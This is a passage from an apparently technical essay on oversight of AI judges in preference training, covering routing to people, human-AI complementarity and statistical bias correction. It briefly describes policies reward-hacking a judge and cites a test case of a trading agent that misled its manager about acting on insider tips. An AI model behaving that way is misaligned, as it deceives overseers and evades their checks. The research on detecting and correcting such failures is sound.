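*Trust or Escalate*, however, sends hard cases to stronger models rather than to people. Mistral-7B judges first, and cases where its confidence is too low go to GPT-3.5 and then, if necessary, to GPT-4. If GPT-4's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict. With a target of 85% agreement with people, it decided 63.2% of the Chatbot Arena pairs, and the two cheaper models made more than four fifths of those decisions. When GPT-4 judged every pair, it agreed with people on about 78%.

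Later systems differ in where they send unsure cases. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) also passes them to a stronger AI judge. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) has the judge search the web first and flags a case for human review only if the judge is still unsure, but the experiments left those cases out instead of having people review them. Having people label the undecided 36.8% of a million pairs would require 368,000 labels and cost at least $368,000 at Lambert's price of a dollar or more each.

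The guarantee covers agreement with ordinary raters, so it has the same problems as their quick and unstable preferences. It also assumes that new cases resemble the calibration pairs. Jung and colleagues tested it on answers from models not used in those pairs, and the guarantee still held in more than 90% of runs. Training a policy against the judge is a more severe shift than switching models. If the policy learns to write bad answers that the judge confidently accepts, those answers never reach a person, and the pipeline may send fewer cases for review as the policy gets worse.

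### Aiming human labels at the judge's mistakes

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) sends selected cases to people, using preference-model scores to find them. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and a preference model is trained on those labels. The researchers then rank the pairs by how far the model's scores support GPT-4o's label. They keep the strongly supported labels and, without asking anyone, reverse those the scores strongly contradict. People label doubtful pairs in between, starting with those closest to the reversed ones. The next preference model is trained on the well-supported labels and several copies of each human label, and the cycle repeats.

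On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, agreement with human preferences rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the dataset. On summaries of Reddit posts, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7%. The choice of cases mattered a great deal, since the same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs from the first dataset produced about a sixteenth of the improvement. Repeating the cycle with no human labels produced almost no improvement.

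Policies trained on the resulting data also did slightly better than policies trained entirely on human labels. On Anthropic's data, they won 58.1% of comparisons with the starting model, while the policies trained on human labels won 55.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged those comparisons, so the result shows what another AI judge preferred. The researchers attribute the advantage to leaving out noisy labels. That is plausible, but dropping labels because they don't fit the pattern may also exclude the views of people with unusual values.

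RLTHF has one safeguard against a judge that is consistently wrong. Before the first cycle, people check a sample, less than 0.1% of the data, of the labels that the preference model supports most strongly. This would expose a judge that had misunderstood the whole task, but it could easily miss a mistake limited to a few kinds of case.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, worked on a much larger scale, with 40 million pairs, and used human labels mainly to direct AI labelling. People carefully labelled a small set of pairs, and the researchers tested a preference model trained on AI labels against that set. For each pair, the system then looked for up to eight similar unlabelled pairs. It looked for all eight if the model had got the original pair wrong, and for fewer the more confident the model had been in a correct answer. AI judges labelled the new pairs after reading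 similar examples that people had labelled. After eight rounds and about a million pairs, the system processed the rest without people, and the researchers kept 26 million.

In the first round, filtering the data with AI judges alone raised the preference model's average score on several benchmarks by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. A second experiment tested what made the human labels useful by having the same annotators work on three similar sets of pairs under different conditions.

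| What annotators had | Gain in the preference model's score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 0.4 points |
| Also a description of the task and guidance for that pair | 1.1 points |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a strict checking procedure | 3.2 points |

Annotators had to search when a response made factual claims and have the code run when it contained a program, and the rules forbade them to leave the decision to an AI. This process is much closer to Christiano's assisted overseer than to a contractor glancing at two responses. The same people's labels were eight times as valuable when they had the means to check their answers, so a router needs to pick the right cases and send them to people with the time and tools to check them.

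### Different mistakes that routers fail to find

The largest test of routing on safety-related judgments is the study that Shi and colleagues published in October 2026. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items in eight datasets. The tasks included spotting deception by an AI, deciding whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, and checking facts. Three people answered each item, and the most common answer counted as the human one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3% of the items and people on 62.5%, but often on different items:

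| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Humans right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Humans wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

A perfect router, which always picked a correct answer when either source had one, would reach 78.0% accuracy. Real routers did much worse. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, rescaling method and human–AI pairing. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source. Some combinations helped. Pooled over the test items, the best rule for pairing Sonnet with unassisted people raised accuracy from 67.0% to 68.0%, compared with 79.1% for a perfect router.

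Shi and colleagues compared three routers, one based on repeated answers and two on the content of the question. They did worst on the deception and robot-safety tasks, where oversight matters most. All three missed the same 59% or so of the available human corrections there, compared with only 3% or 4% in the other five datasets. One reason is that the AI often gave the same wrong answer every time. On unsafe household tasks, Sonnet did this five times out of five in 39 cases that people had judged correctly, so its repeated answers gave no sign that a person should be consulted. The 80 confident errors in the example stand for cases like these.

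Routing worked in an earlier study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They had an AI with a search engine check 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, 50 times each, and used the share of matching answers as the AI's confidence. The AI was right on 87.7% of all the sentences and people on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, people were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Sending those 280 to people raised total accuracy to 89.3%, as the formula predicts.

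When Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini divide questions into subtasks, $h - j$ had the opposite sign. On the 122 questions the model was least sure of, it was right on 37.7% and unassisted people on 28.4%, because questions that were hard for the model were usually even harder for people. On the full test set, the best routing rule scored 0.4 points higher than the AI alone. On the deception tasks, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. To find out whether people are more accurate than the AI on the cases it is unsure of, a developer needs to have people label a sample of those cases before building the router.

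A second AI is a weaker substitute for a person than its accuracy suggests. Shi and colleagues found that Sonnet and Gemini overlapped more in which items they got right (a correlation of 0.60) than people and a model did (0.41). A perfect router would reach 74.9% accuracy choosing between the two models, and 78.1% to 79.1% choosing between a model and people. People were less accurate than Gemini overall, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. Escalating from one model to another, as *Trust or Escalate* does, therefore provides a less independent second judgment than escalating to a person. A much stronger model may make up for this by being right more often.

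### Help that keeps the second opinion

The founder might judge better with an AI assistant, as Christiano's overseer was meant to, but the assistant can also lead her to repeat the judge's mistakes. Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of help. In one, people saw Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini divided the task into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about.

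| Help | Human accuracy overall | Human accuracy where that AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet's three answers | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Gemini's subtasks | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

People who had help corrected far fewer of the AI's errors, even where their overall accuracy rose. The researchers did not assign people to the conditions at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to this result.

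In one case, a trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips, then told its manager that it had considered the tips but had not acted directly on them. The dataset labels this report not deceptive because it disclosed the tips, and all three people who judged it without help agreed. Sonnet listed a reason for each answer. All three people who saw that list called the report deceptive, and they were less confident than the first group. Sonnet was unsure enough for a router to send the case to a person, but that person would have corrected the mistake only without seeing Sonnet's list.

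The loss can cancel much of the benefit of routing. In the example with 1,000 pairs, people got 150 of the 200 unsure pairs right. They might have done so by correcting 60 of the judge's 90 errors and agreeing with 90 of its 110 right answers. If help from the judge reduced corrections in the same proportion as Sonnet's list did, they would correct only about 34 errors. Even if they also accepted eight more right answers, which matches the rise in Shi and colleagues' data, the total number of pairs judged correctly would fall from 870 to 852.

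Jain and colleagues compared nine ways of showing people a fact-checking AI's work. When people saw the AI's verdict together with its reasoning or its confidence, they tended to follow it even when it was wrong. When they saw only its search results and quotations from web pages, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and did not fall where it was wrong (61.5% without help, 64.0% with it). Sending the sentences the AI was unsure about to people who had this help raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

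In a later round, when the pool of raters had more practice, evidence alone no longer improved their accuracy, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced it. Developers would therefore have to keep testing whether AI assistance still makes raters more accurate. For the founder, seeing a courier's price list is safer than seeing an assistant's opinion of the two reviews, and she should record her own view before she reads anyone else's.

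### Uncertain cases and contested cases

We have assumed so far that each case has a right answer that a person might know. A case is *uncertain* when the judge lacks a fact or an argument that would settle it, and *contested* when informed people disagree, so that no label is simply correct. For example, it is uncertain whether $7 covers delivery until someone checks. Once both reviews state the loss accurately, informed people may still disagree about whether the founder should read first about the loss or about the strengths of her menu.

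An AI judge's low confidence can reflect disagreement among people as well as the judge's own likelihood of error. When Jung and colleagues collected several human labels for each of a set of Chatbot Arena pairs, an average of 90.2% of people chose the majority answer on the pairs their system decided, and 81.5% on the pairs it left undecided. They present this as reassuring because the system tends to leave a pair undecided when people disagree about it. But a router built on such a signal will also send people many cases in which one more human label settles little.

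Lail separates the two kinds of doubt by treating the target as a division of opinion instead of a single answer. Let $p$ be the true split of opinion among the experts, and $m$ the current estimate of it, based on the judge's prediction and any expert labels so far. Then

$$H(m) = \mathbb{E}[H(p)] + I$$

where $H$, the entropy, measures how unpredictable a label is. $H(m)$ is the total uncertainty about the next expert's label. $\mathbb{E}[H(p)]$ is the part that comes from real disagreement, which more labels cannot reduce. $I$ is how much one more label should reveal about $p$.

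Suppose the judge predicts that experts will split evenly over two reviews, and its prediction counts for as much as five expert labels, roughly the weight supported by Lail's data. If no expert has labelled the pair, the estimated share who prefer the blunt review is 50%, give or take about 20 percentage points (one standard deviation). If 100 experts have labelled it and split evenly, the estimate is 50%, give or take about 5 points. The total uncertainty about the next expert's choice is the same in both cases, but another label would be of much use only in the first.

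Lail tested this on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people for whether the second sentence followed from the first. Getting more labels for the 10% of pairs with the highest $I$ removed 15.0 units of error in the estimated splits, compared with 8.2 for the 10% with the highest total uncertainty. Simply picking the pairs with the fewest labels so far did about as well, at 14.3, because the judge was about equally unfamiliar with all the pairs. The idea is sound, but the more elaborate method has not yet been shown to be worth the added complexity on real disagreement.

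A judge can also be confident about a contested case, and then no person would review it. *JEV-as-a-Judge* found that on prose with no reference answer, every AI judge tested was confident but performed near chance. Adapting Pan and colleagues' standard for undetermined comparisons would catch more of these cases, because a pair would go to a person whenever the winner depends on a weighting that nobody has specified, however confident the judge is.

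### What to ask, and whom

In an uncertain case, the router should send people a factual question, such as "What does a courier charge for one of these lunches, and do her figures include it?" Anyone with the founder's figures, a price list and enough time can answer it. Several answers are better than one, because the question has a correct answer for them to converge on. In Jain and colleagues' study, individuals who saw the evidence were right about 75% of the time on the uncertain sentences, and their majority was right 84.5% of the time. The answer should then go back to the judge as a fact to use in all similar reviews, since a label alone for one pair wouldn't show what had been wrong.

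Majority voting hides the disagreement in a contested case, where it matters whose answer the developer gets. Attune, one of the datasets Shi and colleagues used, counts a choice between two replies as correct if it matches what the person in the original conversation preferred. Sonnet matched that preference on 53.4% of the test items, and three strangers voting together matched it on 46.1%. The strangers were at a disadvantage because they hadn't seen the earlier conversation, but a hired rater who picks between the founder's two reviews is in much the same position. Sending a contested case to a human brings the answer closer to the overseer's only if the human is the overseer or knows her well.

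So these cases should go to the founder herself, with the facts already settled and the option of saying that either review would do. Asking her about the trade-off is more efficient than asking about one pair at a time, because the judge can apply her answer to every review with the same conflict. For example, if she says that honesty about problems should count for at least half, the blunt review wins in the earlier example. Her first answer may change, so she should see what it implies for a few real reviews and confirm it on another day.

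A model that serves millions of people has no single founder to ask. Its developers can record how opinion divides, keeping a 60–40 split as a 60% label instead of treating the majority's choice as unanimous. They can also let users set the balance. If everyone must have the same balance, choosing it requires what Coyne describes as authority, and routing the case to whichever contractor is free doesn't provide that.

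## Can a small set of human labels correct a biased judge?

Routing sends people the cases a judge is unsure about, so they never see its confident mistakes. People can instead label a random sample of pairs, including ones the judge is confident about. In the routing example, the judge was wrong on 170 of 1,000 pairs and confident on 80 of those. A random sample of 100 pairs would contain about eight confident mistakes and nine unsure ones.

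Developers can estimate the judge's bias by comparing its labels with people's on the sample, then subtract that bias from its results on the rest of the data. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) named this approach in *Prediction-Powered Inference* and proved that it yields valid margins of error without any assumptions about the system that supplies the predictions, which here are the judge's labels.

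### Subtracting the bias

Suppose each of 10,000 pairs contains a kind and a blunt review of somebody's business plan, and the judge prefers the kind one in 62% of them. People and the judge both label another 500 pairs, drawn at random from the same collection. On those, the judge prefers the kind review in 61% and people prefer it in 54%, so the judge's bias is 7 points. The corrected figure is

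$$\hat\theta = \bar f_N - (\bar f_n - \bar h_n) = 62\% - (61\% - 54\%) = 55\%$$

Here $\bar f_N$ is the judge's figure on the large set, and $\bar f_n$ and $\bar h_n$ are the judge's and people's figures on the sample. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, also give the variance of this estimate. If $d$ is the share of pairs on which people and the judge disagree, and $b$ is the bias, the variance is

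$$\frac{\bar f_N(1-\bar f_N)}{N} + \frac{d - b^2}{n}$$

The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. The first term of the variance is tiny because the judge labels so many pairs. The second depends on the 500 human labels, so adding AI labels doesn't reduce it. With 25% disagreement, the standard error is about 2.3 points. The estimate of 54% from the human labels alone has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the judge's 10,000 labels haven't made the estimate more precise.

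Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by letting the data decide how much to use the judge:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar h_n + \lambda\,(\bar f_N - \bar f_n)$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the human figure alone, and setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the simple correction. In the example, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.48 at 25% disagreement and 0.78 at 10%.

| Judge and people disagree on | Human labels alone | Simple correction | Tuned correction |
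|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of pairs | 2.2 points | 2.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 10% of pairs | 2.2 points | 1.5 points | 1.4 points |

The tuned version never does worse than human labels alone in large samples, but it can in very small ones. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) therefore sets a minimum of 15 human labels.

An older correction, common in medical testing, estimates how often the judge errs on each kind of pair and uses those rates to adjust the judge's overall result. Chen and colleagues prove that this method is less precise than subtraction in large samples. In the example with 25% disagreement, its standard error would be about 4.0 points.

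Removing a suspected bias, such as a preference for long answers, without checking it against human labels can make a judge worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports an example from one set of machine-written summaries, where human scores also rose with length (a correlation of 0.79). Removing the judge's supposed length bias there lowered its success at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43.

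A random sample can miss rare mistakes. If the judge makes a particular mistake in one pair in 1,000, a sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no instance of it. The correction also applies to an average, so it shows that the judge picks the kind review too often, but not which of the 10,000 labels are wrong.

### Why a weaker judge saves at most half the labels

How many human labels can a judge replace? Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that the answer depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. However many responses the judge scores, each human label can be worth at most

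$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels used alone. In the example, $\rho^2$ is about 0.25 when judge and people disagree on 25% of pairs, so the 500 human labels are worth at most about 660. At 10% disagreement, $\rho^2$ is about 0.65 and they are worth at most about 1,420.

Their main theorem concerns a judge that is no better than the model it scores. Let $b$ now be the share of the model's responses that are truly good, and $\mathrm{AG}$ the share on which the judge's verdict is correct. If

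$$0.5 \le \mathrm{AG} \le b$$

then $\rho^2$ is at most one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed. The theorem assumes that every score is simply good or bad and that people label a random sample. It covers any method that is unbiased, meaning right on average, and that works only from the scores. The example with kind and blunt reviews falls outside it, because the judge agrees with people on at least 75% of pairs while the kind review wins only 54%.

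To see why the limit holds, suppose an assistant writes 1,000 reviews and 900 are sound. These three judges each give the correct verdict on 900 of them:

| Faulty reviews rejected | Sound reviews rejected | Most that 100 human labels can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 100 of 900 | 180 |
| 50 of 100 | 50 of 900 | 125 |
| 10 of 100 | 10 of 900 | 104 |

Faults are so rare here that a judge with 100 errors has made as many errors as there are faults. The judge in the top row rejects twice as many reviews as it should, while the one in the middle row rejects exactly the right number and so has no bias. The top-row judge is still the most useful, because a developer can subtract a bias but can't recover information missing from the verdicts.

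In the experiments by Dorner and colleagues, the savings were usually smaller than the limit. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the factor exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 stood in for expert raters of chatbot answers, it approached two for some models but never reached it. Replacing yes-or-no verdicts with probabilities raised the factor, but not above two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

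A better judge raises the limit on how many human labels can be saved. One that makes half as many mistakes as the policy could cut the labels needed to a quarter. But the policy improves during training while the judge usually stays fixed, so the savings tend to shrink as the judge loses its advantage.

### From a corrected average to a corrected policy

Training needs more than an average, because the policy learns from many individual comparisons. The same subtraction works on the *loss*, the number that training tries to make small. A preference model's loss is high when its scores contradict the labels. The prediction-powered loss is

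$$L = L^{h}_n + \lambda\,\big(L^{f}_N - L^{f}_n\big)$$

Here, $L^h_n$ is the loss on the sample with human labels, $L^f_n$ is the loss on the same sample with the judge's labels, and $L^f_N$ is the loss on the large set with the judge's labels. At $\lambda = 1$, the model is trained on the judge's labels for the large set, and the sample is used to correct for how those labels differ from human ones.

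If the preference model had to learn just one number, the lead of kind reviews over blunt ones, this loss would set that lead to $\ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.20$, which matches the corrected 55%, instead of the 0.49 that matches the judge's 62%. With $\beta = 0.1$, an assistant that started out writing equal numbers of kind and blunt reviews would end up writing kind ones 88% of the time instead of 99%.

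Training also magnifies the uncertainty. If the corrected figure were off by up to one standard error (2.3 points) in either direction, the share of kind reviews would be anywhere from 75% to 95%.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, built the subtraction into *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate preference model. It relies on the formula for the best policy, which implies that a response's reward is, up to a constant, $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more likely training has made it. DPO puts this implied reward into the standard equation for comparisons and adjusts the policy until it fits the labels. The debiased version minimizes

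$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\ell_j(\text{judge}) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} w_i\,\big[\ell_i(\text{judge}) - \ell_i(\text{human})\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the DPO loss on one pair, $j$ runs over the pairs that only the judge labelled, and $i$ runs over those that people labelled too. The weight $w_i$ matters when the two sets of responses come from different models. If the model behind the large set is three times as likely to write the pair's kind review and half as likely to write its blunt one, the pair counts 1.5 times.

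Xia and colleagues also bound how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one. The part of the bound due to limited human labels grows with $\sqrt{\nu/n}$, where $\nu$ is the rate at which the judge and people disagree and $n$ is the number of human labels. Correcting a judge therefore takes fewer human labels when it disagrees with people less often.

In most of the experiments, the "biased judge" was a dataset's labels with 40% of them reversed at random. The original labels were then restored for 20% of the pairs. The policies were small, with 125 million parameters for film reviews and 1.5 billion for the other tasks. The table gives the trained models' win rates.

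| Task | DPO on the mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO with every label correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weak AI judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

These are large gains over treating all labels as equally good, but it is unclear how much the judge's labels contributed. The baselines don't include a policy trained only on the 20% of pairs with correct labels. Randomly reversing 40% of labels leaves them with a correlation of only about 0.2 with the originals. By Dorner and colleagues' limit, 100 correct labels plus any number of these estimate an average no more precisely than about 104 correct labels would. Much of the gain may come from no longer trusting bad labels.

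Random reversals also differ from the biases that matter most in AI feedback, because they favour no particular kind of answer. The last row is closer to practice, because a small model supplied the judge's labels, which matched the trusted labels on only 62% of pairs. But a larger model supplied the trusted labels and graded the results, so the comparison involved no human judgment. The "human" labels for film reviews also came from a model, GPT-4o mini.

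### Accepting some bias to reduce noise

With few human labels, an unbiased correction can be so noisy that it does more harm than the bias. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, therefore apply only part of it. At each step, training calculates a gradient, the direction in which to change the model's parameters. Their method combines three gradients:

$$\hat g = g^{f}_n + a\,\big(g^{h}_n - g^{f}_n\big) + b\,\big(g^{f}_N - g^{f}_n\big)$$

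The letters mean what they did in the loss, so $g^h_n$ comes from people's labels on the sample, and the other two come from the judge's labels on the sample and on the large set. The number $a$ sets how much of the human correction to apply. At $a = 1$ the combination is unbiased, and at lower values a share $1-a$ of the judge's bias remains. The number $b$ sets how much to use the large set and affects only the noise. When the large set is big enough, the best choice of $a$ is

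$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

where $B$ is the size of the judge's bias and $S$ is the variation in the human gradients that the judge's can't predict. A large bias calls for more correction, and a small sample calls for less. Applied to the share of kind reviews, with 25% disagreement, the same rule gives:

| Human labels | Judge's bias | Share of the correction to apply |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7 points | 93% |
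| 50 | 7 points | 57% |
| 500 | 1 point | 21% |

With 50 labels, the partial correction lowers the typical error from 6.1 points to 4.6, but it leaves 3 points of bias toward kind reviews, which more AI labels won't remove. Frankel and colleagues point out that the factor-of-two limit applies only to unbiased methods, so theirs can beat it. However, the judge's bias has the most influence when human labels are scarcest.

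They tested the method on preference models built from Llama 3.2 3B, training only the final layer, which produces the score. Of about 78,000 response pairs, 5% kept their trusted labels and other models labelled the rest. The last four columns show how often each preference model picked the better response in new pairs.

| Source of the other labels | Agreement with trusted labels | Trusted labels only | All labels pooled | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
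|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2 large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scorer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align was best in every row, and pooling did worse than trusted labels alone when the judge was poor. In the bottom row, using a scorer that agrees with people no more often than chance still raised accuracy by 5 points, which is odd because such a scorer should carry almost no information about their preferences. Part of ABC-Align's advantage may therefore come from damping noisy updates, which other techniques could also do.

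The method also worked when Frankel and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama 3.2 3B with DPO on about 60,000 pairs, after reversing 10% of the labels outside the trusted set. With trusted labels for 5% of the pairs, it reached 72% accuracy on new pairs, compared with 69% for the unbiased correction. Training on trusted labels alone reached 68%, even when 30% of the pairs had them.

### When the policy changes

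A bias measured at the start of training can be badly out of date by the end. In the earlier example of reward hacking, 70 of 100 reviews were right throughout, but the judge accepted 72 at first and 90 later. Subtracting the original 2-point bias from the later rate would give an estimate of 88%, 18 points too high.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a judge's error rates differed between two models that answered the same biology questions. The judge, Mistral Large, accepted Qwen 2.5 7B's right answers 38 percentage points more often than its wrong ones, but the gap was only 9 points for Gemma 3 12B. In these tests, applying the error rates measured on one model's answers to both models could produce a confident comparison that ranked them in the wrong order.

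Xia and colleagues' second method, DIPO, reweights the existing human labels as the policy changes during training, giving a pair more weight if its responses have become more likely. This raised the win rate for film reviews from 79.9% to 87.4%, compared with 96.4% when every label was correct. But if the policy learns a trick that appears in none of the labelled responses, reweighting the old labels cannot reveal it.

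Frankel and colleagues instead measure the bias again at every training step. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on school mathematics. A program checked the answers to some problems, and a less reliable preference model scored the rest. With checked answers for 5% of the problems, the policy solved 72.1% of new problems, between 1.5 and 2 percentage points more than with the unbiased correction. Checking an answer by program takes almost no effort, so new labels were easy to get at every step. To train a model to review business plans this way, people would have to keep rating new responses throughout training.

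### Whose judgment the correction recovers

All these methods treat the human labels as the truth, so they move the judge toward the preferences of whoever supplied the labels. If hurried contractors wrote them, the result is an accurate estimate of what hurried contractors prefer. If the judge was closer than the contractors to considered judgment, the correction makes the judge worse.

Suppose the raters, who chose the kind review in 54% of pairs, would choose it in only 40% after spending an afternoon with each plan. The corrected estimate of 55% would then be 15 points too high, and more quick labels would not fix that. Fifty of these slower judgments, used without the judge, would avoid this bias and have a standard error of about 7 points. They would take 150 hours at three hours each, compared with less than seven hours for 500 quick labels at 48 seconds each. The developer would also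 need new slow judgments whenever the policy's reviews changed much.
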